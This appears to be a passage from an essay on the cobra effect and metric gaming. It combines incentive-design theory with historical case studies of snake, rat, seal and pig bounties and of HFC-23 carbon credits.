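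Paying no bonus can be the best choice even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder remodelling a house for an owner who can measure his punctuality but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and an hour spent on either is equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality draws all his effort there. A fixed fee is better, because he will work willingly up to a point and has no reason to neglect either. If the tasks can be separated, they recommend giving the measurable ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

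The same approach can handle outright manipulation. If an agent can inflate the measure by wasting some effort, the employer chooses a rate that balances the waste against the real work. An official who knew the costs of breeding in the earlier example could do this too, by holding the bounty just under 0.30 so that the villager would hunt. But the formula is useful only to someone who knows what to include in it, and an official who has never thought of breeding would leave it out.

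### An agent who knows which actions count

In Baker (1992), *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, the principal (who offers the contract) rewards the agent (who works under it) for something other than the principal's own objective. The agent knows more than the principal about when an action will change the measure and when it will do any good. Such a contract generally falls short of the best possible outcome, even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

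Suppose a garage pays a mechanic according to the value of the parts he bills. Half the cars have worn brakes and half are sound, and only the mechanic can tell which. On a car with worn brakes, a unit of effort is worth 4 to the garage and adds 1 to the bill. On a sound car, it is worth nothing and adds 3. Effort a costs the mechanic a²/2. If the garage pays him b for each unit billed, he puts in effort b on a car with worn brakes and 3b on a sound one.

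The best rate in this setting is

b = E[V′P′] / E[P′²]

where V′ is the effect of effort on value, P′ is its effect on the measure, and E means the average over situations. Here it comes to 2/5, or 0.4. The average gain per car, after subtracting the cost of the mechanic's effort, is 0.4. It would be 4 if the owner could direct his effort herself. Now reverse the measure, so that effort adds 3 to the bill on worn brakes and 1 on sound cars. On average the bill responds to effort exactly as before, but the best rate is 1.2 and the gain is 3.6. A measure is good in this model if it responds most when the work is worth most. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, separates a measure's failure to do this, which he calls distortion, from the risk that a noisy measure imposes on the agent.

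Baker's principal, the garage owner, can't see which car is in the garage, but she knows that some cars are sound and how much a mechanic can bill on them. If she instead thought every job was like the worn brakes, she would set the rate b at 4, which would be ideal if she were right. The mechanic would put in 4 units of effort on worn brakes and 12 on sound cars, and the garage and mechanic together would lose an average of 32 per car. This is a cobra effect, even though the mechanic, cars and measure are the same as before. An owner who knew about the padding would have offered a tenth of that rate and tolerated some padding.

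### People who respond to a published rule

Computer scientists met the same problem when designing scoring systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan. Their early work on "strategic classification" treated every response to a published rule as deception. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) instead asked which rules lead people to put their effort where the evaluator wants it. In their model, each kind of effort changes a person's visible features by known amounts. They found that if some rule that never penalizes better features can produce the desired mix of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too.

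Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to a student's exam and 1 to her homework, while an hour of copying adds nothing to the exam and 4 to the homework. If the exam and homework count equally, copying earns 4 marks an hour and study earns 3. If the exam counts three times as much, study earns 7 and copying still earns 4, so she studies.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out how much the evaluator has to know for this to work. They define the improvement from a rule as the average of the goal after people respond to the rule, minus the average before. The rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. In one example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will improve if contributing makes people better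 engineers, but not if good engineers simply tend to contribute. The company's past records may look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose a procedure could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or report that none exists. One could then work out which variable causes the other in every pair of connected variables by applying the procedure once to each pair. Observational data alone generally can't settle that, so the procedure would need something more. They add that good incentives may still be possible, but that designing them without causal reasoning is unlikely to work.

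Under their definition, a rule can encourage improvement even if it rewards a feature that has no effect on the goal, as long as the easiest way to change that feature involves changing something that does. A rule therefore doesn't have to reward only things that cause the goal. The snake bounty at 0.20 worked this way. Handing in a carcass does nothing to the wild population, but the easiest way to get one was hunting, which reduces it.

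Breeding cobras is gaming by this definition, whatever the official believed. Miller and colleagues separate responses that help from responses that don't. Cobra effects and gaming a known target both belong to the second group, and they differ in what the regulator had in mind.

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) show in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that an evaluator who lacks causal knowledge in advance can experiment by publishing different rules and observing the results. With d visible features and enough people in each trial, d + 1 trials are enough to find approximately the best weighted sum. One trial offers no reward, and each of the others rewards a single feature. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the hidden features are or how many exist.

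"The Cobra Effect" uses the example of a car insurer that sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Buying a new car makes people drive more carefully to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches them something useful about other road users but makes them more reckless overall. In this example, a reward for owning a car improves the safety outcome by 2 units, a reward for driving a minivan changes nothing, and a reward for the licence makes the outcome worse by 1. The insurer's old data would have misled it about minivans, since careful parents often drive them. Four trials would reveal the effects of these rewards, even though the insurer never observes defensive driving.

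*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) takes a related approach, using changes in the assessment rule as a source of variation to estimate causes. According to the paper, this approach doesn't carry over directly to the model of Shavit and colleagues, in which the rule can't serve as a valid instrument.

These trials look like an answer to the cobra effect because they work on hidden causes, but they have two requirements that a bounty office would struggle to meet. First, the evaluator has to observe the true outcome after each trial. An insurer eventually sees accidents, but nobody was counting wild cobras. Second, Shavit and colleagues assume that people's responses grow in proportion to the reward. The villager instead switches from hunting to breeding once the bounty is high enough, and trials below that point would miss the switch. Shavit and colleagues also warn that the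 evaluator's decisions are less accurate during the trials, and that the trials suit cases where the outcome arrives quickly.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Every metric has causes that nobody has listed. Besides breeding, the official's model of the carcass count left out snake diseases, flooded roads and children who find dead snakes by the road. A statistician would put these into an error term, and an official who had missed the breeding could claim that it covered breeding too. Knowledge within a government is also uneven, so a clerk may have heard of a breeder long before the governor does. Once an official finds the first pens, even a breeder who carries on exactly as before is gaming a known target.

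This objection to a sharp boundary seems correct, but the two ends of the scale need different remedies. When a regulator knows how people can raise the metric, she can estimate how hard each method is for them and adjust the weights or the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula does this for a wage, and the exam example does it for marks. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* does it for a scoring rule and tests the method on phone users in Kenya.

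Reweighting can't reduce the weight on something that isn't in the model, and it may make matters worse. Suppose the student in the exam example can also buy leaked questions, which adds 3 marks to her exam for each hour she spends on it. When exam and homework counted equally, this earned her 3 an hour, less than copying. With the exam counting three times as much, it earns her 9, more than studying, so the school has stopped the cheating it knew about but made cheating it didn't know about worthwhile. Similarly, Manheim (2018) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience picks better basketball players than height alone, but is only a partial solution without a clear causal model of what makes a good player.

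When agents exploit a cause the regulator ignored, the regulator has to discover it, inspect for it, or measure the goal in a way the trick doesn't affect. The last option doesn't require anyone to guess the trick. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives an example from English hospitals, which in the 2000s had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they had been.

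A gap of 21 percentage points is a good reason to investigate, though patients may misremember their wait or count it from a different moment. The survey couldn't show what the hospitals were doing. Some kept patients queuing in ambulances, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. A second measurement exposes only the tricks that don't change its results, so the survey would have missed the hospitals that cancelled operations to bring more staff into the emergency department, because their emergency patients really did wait less.

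The remedies overlap. An inspection also catches tricks that the regulator knew about, and a lower reward also makes unknown ones less attractive. So the distinction is useful mainly for deciding what to do first. A regulator who reweights a metric when the problem is a cause they left out may spend years adjusting the wrong numbers.

### Designing for causes nobody has listed

Most of Manheim's advice can be applied to this problem. Before choosing a metric, he recommends writing down how it is supposed to relate to the goal, and then *pre-gaming* it by taking the agent's place and looking for the easiest way to raise the number. In the bounty office, someone would have had to ask how to get 300 carcasses without going into the fields. This exercise can uncover an ignored cause in an afternoon, but only if someone in the room thinks of it. Thomas and Uminsky would bring in qualitative accounts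 and the people the metric affects, who in this case would probably include some who keep snakes.

No such exercise finds everything, so Manheim also wants regular reviews of how people are behaving. Overzealous selling, for example, tends to show up later as fewer repeat customers.

Using several metrics helps if the same trick doesn't raise all of them. Thomas and Uminsky mention the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and mentoring. Manheim warns that adding tests in more subjects does nothing if pupils can cheat on all of them. Paying for cobra heads as well as skins would have had the same weakness, but a survey of snakebites would not.

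Other methods make the reward less certain. A regulator can keep the metric secret, choose some of the weights after people have acted, or draw the weights at random. These methods discourage even tricks that the regulator hasn't thought of, because people can't be sure that a trick will be rewarded. But they also make honest work less rewarding and can seem unfair, and a secret metric leaks out as people see who gets rewarded. Uncertainty also isn't always enough. If the government paid the bounty of 2 on a random half of all carcasses, the villager would still breed cobras, because he would expect an average of 1 per carcass and would breed them for anything above 0.30.

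Limiting the reward works better in his case. Suppose the government pays for no more than 100 carcasses from each person, the most he could catch in his 100 hours. Hunting and breeding would then each earn him 200. Breeding would save him about 67 hours, but he has no other use for the time and the pens would cost him 60, so he hunts. The official has prevented breeding without knowing it was possible. This depends on the cost of the pens, and on the villager not handing in extra carcasses through his cousins. Manheim also notes that a limit can become a target, as when regulators capped the hours airline crews could work and airlines tried to schedule them as close to the cap as possible.

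His last suggestion is to consider not measuring at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder paid a fixed fee is one case where this is the best policy even in theory.

### Telling the cases apart

| Case | Who acts | What the regulator knew | Does anyone change a cause? | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alters its own metric | The regulator | Possibly everything | Yes, or the metric itself | Let someone else measure |
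| Campbell's-law case | An agent with no reward, before the regulator selects | May know what else affects the metric | Not necessarily; the agent can simply select | Compare the shortlist with the full pool |
| Non-causal cobra effect | A rewarded agent | That the metric is imperfect | No, the agent selects harder | Select less strictly and check the extreme cases |
| Gaming a known target | A rewarded agent | How agents can raise the metric, though not always when they do | Yes | Reweight, lower the reward or split the job |
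| Normal cobra effect | A rewarded agent | Left out the cause or treated it as constant | Yes | Look for the cause, inspect, or measure the goal separately |

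## Historical records of animal bounties

To identify a past cobra effect, a historian has to know what a government paid for, what people did to collect the money, and what officials had expected them to do. Ledgers usually show what the government paid for. The other two are harder to establish, because people hide fraud and officials rarely write down what they take for granted. Many of the best-known examples are bounties on animals, and some are much better documented than others.

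### Snakes in British India

The popular story is set in Delhi. The economist Bibek Debroy, then chairman of the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, wrote in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* that he had seen nothing to suggest it ever happened. The records of suspected snake breeding come from other parts of India, and the Friends of Snakes Society has collected many of them. The society rescues snakes and wants the story dropped, so it is not a neutral source, but it gives dates and archive file numbers that let others check its quotations.

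In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province covering much of southern India, began paying two annas, or threepence, for every venomous snake killed. In March of that year it paid for 74 snakes. In March 1873 it paid for 425,057, about a third of the year's total of more than 1.25 million. The bill for the year came to £15,728. On 28 May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras.

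That September the *Morning Advertiser*, citing a medical journal, reported an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money. The writer doubted it because so much of the land was scrub and prickly pear that there seemed to him to be no limit to the number of snakes people could catch. He attributed the cut in the reward to its cost.

Breeding is a poor explanation for the rise from 74 to 425,057 in a year. The scheme was new, so the first figure was probably low because few people had heard of it. The reward covered every venomous species, and any cobra that hatched after the announcement was less than a year old. Wild cobras also seem to have been plentiful. Edward Nicholson, a doctor who ran a similar scheme in Bangalore in 1873, put their number there at around 1,000 per square mile. If cobras were that easy to hunt, few people would have bothered to build pens to breed them.

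Some of the dead snakes may have been harmless. Nicholson described townsmen arriving with a harmless snake noosed to the end of a long stick, followed by a crowd admiring their courage. If clerks in Madras could not tell harmless snakes from venomous ones, they paid bounties for snakes that posed no danger to people.

Nobody counted the surviving snakes, but officials recorded human deaths from snakebite. According to *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), a British Library blog post based on the India Office Records, snakebite killed 1,033 people in the Madras Presidency in 1871–72 and 2,094 in 1872–73. Recorded deaths doubled while people were killing over a million snakes. But recorded deaths from tigers, bears and other wild animals also rose, from 227 to 519, and a snake bounty can hardly have caused that. Better reporting probably accounts for much of both increases, so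 we can't tell from these figures whether the bounty saved lives.

Nicholson's trial in Bangalore is the closest these records come to an experiment. He first paid eight annas for each cobra, and one group of villages eagerly sent him bags of as many as 20 at a time. When he cut the price to three annas, he received considerably fewer. He concluded that no price would work. A low reward would bring in too few cobras to matter, while a high one would lead people to look for them "in distant places" and keep them alive until they could sell them. The government would then pay without limit, and Bangalore would have nearly as many cobras as before.

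In Nicholson's account, the cause that officials might have ignored is the supply of cobras from elsewhere, and no one has to breed them. But Nicholson was making a prediction and reported no actual case. He made it before anyone had committed to a high reward, so people who later brought in cobras from far away would have been gaming a known target. He recommended letting local people kill cobras or not as they pleased, and the Chief Commissioner of Mysore agreed.

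Officials in Bombay used breeding as an argument in the same way. People destroyed 140,828 snakes in the district of Ratnagiri during 1876, yet snakes still killed far more people than other animals did. In a resolution of 23 April 1877, the Bombay government rejected a higher reward because it "would be simply to put a premium on breeding them". The resolution cited no breeder or investigation. Anyone in the province who bred snakes for the reward after that date would have been using a method the government had already thought of.

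In December 1876 the *Driffield Times*, an English local paper, repeated an insinuation that people in Bengal had reared nine-tenths of the 82,391 cobras killed there in 1875. It gave no evidence for this figure, which would mean about 74,000 captive snakes. The Friends of Snakes Society calls the claim absurd, partly because a trial in Bengal the year before had brought in only handfuls of cobras. That comparison is weak evidence, since the trial ran for six months from November, outside the snake season, and in at least one district people had to deliver their cobras alive.

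In 1887 the Bombay government asked naturalists whether people in the districts of Satara and Ratnagiri were breeding snakes in confinement for the reward. The Bombay Natural History Society printed the answer in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). H. M. Phipson, the society's honorary secretary, thought such breeding "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement, and two of the other venomous species would need a very carefully built enclosure.

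Phipson also suggested where the rumours came from. People who lived in the jungle often picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. Others might occasionally have kept a pregnant saw-scaled viper briefly and claimed the reward for its young. He saw little harm in this and wanted the government to encourage egg collecting.

Egg collecting removes snakes from the wild, but it also makes the count a worse measure of the danger. Many hatchlings would have died in the wild before growing up, so killing 100 hatchlings from collected eggs prevents fewer snakes from reaching or continuing adulthood than killing 100 full-grown snakes. If officials assumed that every carcass was a full-grown snake, people who hatched eggs at home were raising the count through a cause the officials had left out. This would be a mild cobra effect, and it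 is better supported than breeding, though Phipson gave no figures.

In a note of November 1891, Sir Joseph Fayrer of the India Office dismissed the breeding theory as a "futile" objection to rewards, because venomous snakes take so long to reach full size that breeding them would never pay. Fayrer supported the rewards, so he had a motive to dismiss objections to them. This seems to make him a weaker witness, although the Friends of Snakes Society considers him an especially good one because of that support.

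His reasoning also has gaps. A snake's growing time matters only if officials refuse to pay for small ones, and Phipson's account implies that they paid for hatchlings. Whether breeding is profitable also depends on the bounty, as the worked example showed, so an argument that it can never be profitable would have to hold across the whole range of rewards. Fayrer's own table from 1878 lists rewards from half an anna, the lowest rate in Bombay, to two rupees, or 32 annas, in the North-West Provinces. Two annas was roughly a day's pay in Bengal, so if wages in the North-West Provinces were similar, one snake there was worth about 16 days' pay.

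The Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the story "almost certainly never happened", though it reports only that its search found no contemporary documentation of a breeding operation and no prosecution. How much this proves depends on the claim being tested. The lack of records is good evidence against the complete legend, because officials would probably have written about it if a government had cancelled a bounty and breeders had then released their snakes in large numbers. The Bombay government in particular would surely have mentioned a known case, since it was looking for a reason to keep rewards low.

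This evidence is much weaker support for the claim that nobody anywhere kept a few snakes for the reward. The 1887 note ends with the remark that district officers often mentioned rumours of such practices, and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better". The Friends of Snakes Society quotes Phipson's reply accurately but leaves out this ending. Phipson and Fayrer both argued from what they thought likely, and neither described a search of anyone's house. The only fraud the society reports from official papers was by officials, some of whom falsified records or paid inflated claims under earlier wildlife bounties.

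### Rats in Hanoi

The Hanoi story has firmer support. In 1902 the French authorities feared that plague would reach the city from southern China, and the new sewers under the French quarter were full of rats. The city paid Vietnamese catchers to kill the rats in the sewers and offered the public one cent a rat. The historian Michael Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that city hall accepted tails as proof because it did not want thousands of dead rats brought into the centre.

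The city had thus assumed that each tail meant one dead rat from Hanoi. Vann describes three ways people made this assumption false. Some cut off a rat's tail and let the animal go, leaving it free to breed more rats with tails. Others farmed rats in villages just outside the city. Still others traded in rats from across Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. Demanding whole carcasses would have stopped the first practice but not the other two.

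Vann drew on several kinds of document, starting with a file in the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence. It contains about a hundred identical forms, dated from April to July 1902, that list the number of rats killed each day in two districts of the city. The figures start in the hundreds, reach 7,442 on 19 May and peak at 20,114 on 12 June. They then fall until the last form, which records none. The file contains no explanation for these changes.

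The forms are good evidence of what officials recorded, but they contain no record of farms or tailless rats. Vann's account of those draws on other archival sources, memoirs and medical records, which he found over several years in Aix, Marseille, Paris and Hanoi. He told Freakonomics that a health official found a rat farm while checking a village on the edge of the city. In his interviews, he doesn't identify the document that records this visit, or say how many farms there were or what share of the tails came from them. He first published the research in 2003, in an article listed as "Of Rats, Rice, and Race" in Sacramento State's *Michael G. Vann's Publications*.

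It is unclear whether the peak of 20,114 rats is connected to the tail bounty. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* says that hired catchers killed those rats and that the city turned to the public only afterwards. In that case, the forms cover the period before the fraud. But in the 2020 interview by Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, the bounty begins in April after the sewer workers refuse to hunt rats, and officials discover the farms about three months later, which would be July, when the forms stop. On this version, some of the 20,114 rats may have still been alive, with only their tails removed.

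Even without fraud, large catches could have failed to reduce the rat population. Saigoneer reports that each pair of rats produces 35 to 70 young a year. At the lower rate, about 210,000 rats could replace 10,000 killed every day, if none died of other causes.

Nobody had a census of Hanoi's rats, so the common claim that the city ended up with more than it started with is hard to support. Debroy states it as fact in The Week, and Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious to find their money increasing the number of rats. Cutting off tails leaves the population roughly where it would have been with no bounty. The bounty could have increased the population only if farmed or imported rats got loose in the city. Vann told Gilbert that traffickers brought tails to Hanoi, but he told Franceschini that they brought rats. The difference matters for a city worried about plague because rats,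 unlike severed tails, can carry live fleas into houses.

Most of the surviving accounts are French, as Vann acknowledges, and Vietnamese views are much harder to find. Officials might have exaggerated the cheating to excuse a failed campaign, but the story also made them look foolish, and a live rat with no tail is unusually direct evidence that someone cut off its tail and let it go. Vann also says the authorities thought they had found a great plan, which suggests they had not anticipated these tricks. Hanoi therefore fits the strict definition of a cobra effect well, although the size of the effect is unknown.

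### Forged noses and tails in New England

Surviving accounts of seal bounties are detailed enough to estimate how much of the money went to cheats. Fishermen in Maine and Massachusetts blamed seals for eating their catch, and both states paid people to kill the animals. In *Seal Bounties in Maine and Massachusetts, 1888 to 1962*, Lelli, Harris and Aboueissa (2009) found 40,521 payments in state, county and town accounts. Massachusetts at first paid for tails, while Maine paid for noses.

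Seal noses and tails were both easy to fake. According to Fishermen's Voice's *Back Then*, hunters shaped a piece of sealskin into a nose, buffed off the hair and sewed in horsehair for whiskers. They let it go rancid so that nobody would want to examine it closely. In January 1904, prosecutors in Portland, Maine, charged several men with false claims. Two had reportedly handed in 86 fake noses in one day. Four years later, several men from Maine faced accusations in Massachusetts, where newspapers reported that they had made as many as 150 tails from a single pelt.

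The payments support the accusations. Portland paid for 208 seals in 1903 and 2,632 in 1904, and this rise made up about three-quarters of the increase across Maine. The dates don't quite match, though. One of the men charged in January 1904 allegedly admitted collecting $1,000 for fake noses in 1903, or 1,000 noses at a dollar each, but the accounts list only 208 for all of Portland that year. Towns paid the hunters first and then claimed the money back from the state, so one explanation is that the 1904 accounts include noses from 1903. Otherwise, the surge in claims would have come after the arrests.

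The ignored cause here is the number of noses a person can get from one seal, which a clerk would naturally assume is one. But when Massachusetts was debating its bounty in 1888, a legislator objected that a seal's flippers look so much like its tail that towns would pay five times for each animal. The legislature chose tails anyway. The later fakes were a cobra effect if his colleagues dismissed the objection, but gaming of a known target if they believed him and accepted the risk. The records don't show which happened, and individual legislators may have differed.

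Hunters also carried seal parts across state lines. From 1895 to 1905 Massachusetts paid three dollars for a tail and Maine paid one dollar for a nose, so a hunter could in principle collect twice for the same seal. The St. Croix Historical Society's *The “Seal Nose” scam* describes people taking noses and tails to whichever place paid more. It also mentions a New Hampshire bounty, for which Lelli and colleagues found no evidence, so its details call for some caution. But one of the men accused in 1908 reportedly said he had killed his seals in Maine and taken the tails to Massachusetts. This was illegal and distorted each state's figures, although each of these tails still came from a dead seal.

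Lelli and colleagues treated only 4,109 payments, about 10% of those they found, as possibly false. These were all the payments in Portland in 1904 and all those from 1906 to 1908 in seven Massachusetts towns where people suspected fraud. The researchers could not rule out fraud elsewhere. In Boston, for example, payments rose from 136 in 1906 to 1,491 in 1908, but they found no confirmation of fraud there.

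Despite the forged noses, the number of payments probably understated the number of deaths, because hunters shot seals from small boats and many of the animals sank or escaped wounded. One fisherman complained that "anyone will shoot three and get one". Assuming that hunters lost between half and two-thirds of the seals they hit, and allowing for fraud and missing records, Lelli and colleagues estimate that the bounty hunt killed between 72,284 and 135,498 seals.

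The bounty may well have achieved its purpose overall, despite a cobra effect in a few towns. When a biologist first counted seals along the whole Maine coast in 1973, he found 5,796 harbour seals and about 30 grey seals, even though the bounties had ended years earlier. Lelli and colleagues find it hard to imagine that so much killing did not reduce the population. They can't attribute all of the decline to the bounty, because people could also kill seals without claiming a bounty.

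Massachusetts repealed its seal bounty in 1908 and brought it back in 1919, this time requiring hunters to present the whole skin as well as the nose. This made it much harder to claim several bounties for one seal. A legislature that knew about the fake noses could change the metric to exclude them without measuring the seal population.

### Pigs at Fort Benning

In June 2007 the US Army base at Fort Benning, Georgia, began paying hunters for the tails of wild pigs, which were damaging rare plants and interfering with training. The base aimed to eradicate the pigs. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, report that hunters had claimed bounties on 1,138 pigs by February 2008. By then the programme had cost $57,296, including $16,346 for bait and $5,000 for traps.

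The researchers were already monitoring the pigs in two areas of about 36 square kilometres each, so unlike the officials in Hanoi, they could measure progress without relying on tails. Their cameras took a picture every three minutes, and they estimated pig density from how many pigs appeared at each site each day.

| | South area | North area |
|---|---|---|
| Bait, traps and night hunting | Allowed | Banned |
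| Pigs hunters reported killing | 78 | 12 |
| Pigs per km² in the first survey (95% interval) | 1.52 (1.19–1.93) | 1.58 (1.15–2.18) |
| Pigs per km² in the last survey (95% interval) | 3.52 (3.01–4.12) | 1.95 (1.49–2.54) |
| Young per adult female, first survey | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Young per adult female, last survey | 3.38 | 2.91 |

Density more than doubled in the south. The rise in the north is small enough to be estimation error, since the two intervals overlap widely, but neither area shows any sign of a fall.

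Ditchkoff and colleagues suggest that the programme fed the pigs. The base gave hunters bait to attract pigs, and over six months of the programme they spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of food waste from the base's cafeterias. A severe drought was also ending, and the autumn of 2007 brought an unusually large acorn crop. Well-fed pigs breed earlier and have larger or more frequent litters.

Hunters' preference for trophy boars may have made things worse. Adult males made up 45% of the pigs killed in the south area, and removing them does little to slow reproduction, because one male can mate with many females. The base paid the same for any tail, whether from a boar or a pregnant sow. Before the bounty, hunters killed an average of 939 pigs a year without reducing the population.

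It is uncertain how much of the increase came from the bait. The rise was larger in the south, where hunters could use bait, which fits the theory. But the south was mostly hardwood bottomland and the north mostly pine, so the south probably had more acorns too. The researchers also put out corn at their cameras in both areas. Pig density in the south had started unusually low compared with the 2.74 pigs per square kilometre that earlier surveys found there in 2006, so some of the rise may have been a recovery that would have happened without any bounty. The base had no comparable area outside the programme to show how large that recovery would have been.

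The Fort Benning bounty was not a cobra effect in the strict sense, because no agent manipulated the metric. The hunters who shot boars came closest, since they collected the full reward for kills that contributed little to the goal. But hunters like trophies anyway, so the reward doesn't explain their choice, and each boar killed still meant one fewer pig. The base itself chose to use bait, which made pigs easier to shoot but probably also helped them multiply. That makes the program a failed bounty, and perhaps a perverse incentive.

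The popular version includes manipulation. In 2012 Freakonomics reported rumours that people had bought tails from pig farms, but it found no proof. Jason Daffin, a local meat processor, said that people had occasionally called to ask him to save tails, and that he had refused. Another man said that a friend with a pig farm had received offers. Robert Holtfreter, one of the three researchers, doubted some of the hunters' reports, such as one of 30 pigs killed on a sandy hill where tanks drove. A biologist at the base had no record of bought tails. Almost everyone the reporter spoke to had heard the rumours, but no one thought the cheating was widespread.

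Holtfreter and his co-authors don't mention any of this. They say that bounties have often led to fraud or farming elsewhere, but they don't allege either at Fort Benning. Their density estimates come from the cameras and would stand even if hunters had bought half of the tails. In that case, fewer pigs would have been removed, and each would have cost more to remove.

The base paid $25 for each tail until it raised the price to $40 in January 2008. If it bought each of the 1,138 tails at one of these two prices, the total of $35,950 means it bought 638 at the lower price and 500 at the higher. That is about 91 a month up to December, and 250 a month in January and February. We would expect such an increase if hunters had started buying tails, but also if the higher price had sent more of them out to hunt a growing population. In the south area, where hunters had reported 44 kills by early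 January, they reported another 34 over the next month. Nobody can tell the two explanations apart without some way of checking where the tails came from.

### How these cases became known

Vann opened the Hanoi file because he was bored with tax documents and its title sounded morbid. When he published the story in 2003, he expected a few dozen colleagues to read it. The producers of Freakonomics called him in 2012, and economists and business journalists began to cite his article after the programme. The presenter had also sent a producer to look for other instances of the cobra effect for the same episode. A search like that finds bounties that went wrong in entertaining ways, but it is unlikely to find a town clerk who paid a few dollars a year for real seals.

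A list of famous cases can't show how often bounties produce a cobra effect. If people retell the failures more often than the successes, the list makes the effect look too common. But the list also undercounts cheating, because historians learn mostly about the people who were caught. A villager who kept a few snakes in a jar and told nobody would have left no trace.

Ditchkoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bounties usually failed to reduce the target species significantly or cost-effectively. These studies cover more programmes than the popular stories do, but the failures they describe had several causes. Rabbits and mice bred faster than people could kill them, and some rewards were too low to interest anyone. Other rewards were high enough to make fraud worth the risk, and only these cases could involve a cobra effect.

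A single well-documented case can still establish that people will exploit a particular weakness. The forged noses show that a clerk who pays for part of an animal may pay for the same animal more than once, and a legislature can act on that without knowing how many other bounties have the same problem. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would have to choose a set of programmes before knowing how they turned out, and examine those without scandals as carefully as those with them.

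## Carbon credits for destroying waste gas

Chemical plants that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas called HFC-23 left much fuller records than snake catchers did. Their operators published regular monitoring reports, most of which showed how much the plant had produced, how much HFC-23 this had created and how much of that gas the plant had burned. Outsiders could therefore examine most of the plants in the scheme, including those nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

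HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a gas used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners and to make non-stick plastics. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 usually also makes 1.4 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23. Plants with no legal or financial reason to do otherwise released the HFC-23 into the air. Under the accounting rules of the time, one tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

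The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, gave plants in developing countries a financial reason to destroy HFC-23. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in industrialized countries bought these credits, and each credit let them emit one more tonne. A UN body, the CDM Executive Board, set the rules for each type of project, and those for HFC-23 were numbered AM0001. According to a note by the Methodologies Panel, the expert group that advises the Board on its rules, a small number of HFC-23 projects had earned 52% of all credits issued by June 2010 (*Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”*).

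### What the credits rewarded

The regulator here was the Executive Board, and the agents were the plant operators. The goal was for the world to emit less than it would have without the scheme. Nobody can measure that directly, because it depends on what each plant would have done if the scheme had never existed. The metric was the amount of HFC-23 that a plant destroyed, which a meter can record. Without any limits, the number of credits was

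credits = 11,700 × w × Q

where Q is the plant's output of HCFC-22 in tonnes, and w is the *waste generation rate*, the tonnes of HFC-23 it makes for each tonne of HCFC-22.

Operators have some control over w, which varies with how heavily they load the plant, the type and age of the catalyst, and other operating conditions. Without credits, they would want w to be low, because they pay for the fluorine that ends up in HFC-23 but can't sell it as HCFC-22. Credits give them a reason to keep w high.

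Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and now destroys all its HFC-23. Suppose also that without credits, its HFC-23 output would have been 1.1% of its HCFC-22 output.

| | Ratio stays at 1.1% | Operator runs at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destroyed | 110 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Credits earned | 1.29 million | 3.51 million |
| Fall in the plant's own emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | 1.29 million | 1.29 million |
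| Extra emissions the credits allow elsewhere | 1.29 million | 3.51 million |
| Net change in world emissions | 0 | +2.22 million |

The plant burns the extra 190 tonnes of HFC-23, so they never reach the air. The harm comes when buyers use the credits to emit 3.51 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, although the plant would have emitted only 1.29 million without the credits.

The operator gives up very little to do this. Each tonne of HFC-23 uses up material that could have made about 1.2 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth roughly €2,000 at the record Chinese price of 2010. Burning it costs about another €2,000. The 11,700 credits would bring in €93,600 at €8 each. China took 65% of this revenue in tax, which would still leave the operator almost €33,000. These prices come from Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, a 2010 analysis by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

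### The warnings and the two limits

On 7 October 2004, before any plant had received credits, Schneider, Graichen and Stricker of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, warned the Board about most of what could go wrong (*Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, 2004). The rules then allowed a ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 of up to 4%. They calculated that at that ratio and a price of $10 a credit, a plant would earn $4.54 from credits for each kilogram of HCFC-22 it made, after paying to destroy the waste. Making the HCFC-22 cost about $1.70 a kilogram. At any price above roughly $4 a credit, it would be profitable to build a plant just to burn its waste, without selling any HCFC-22.

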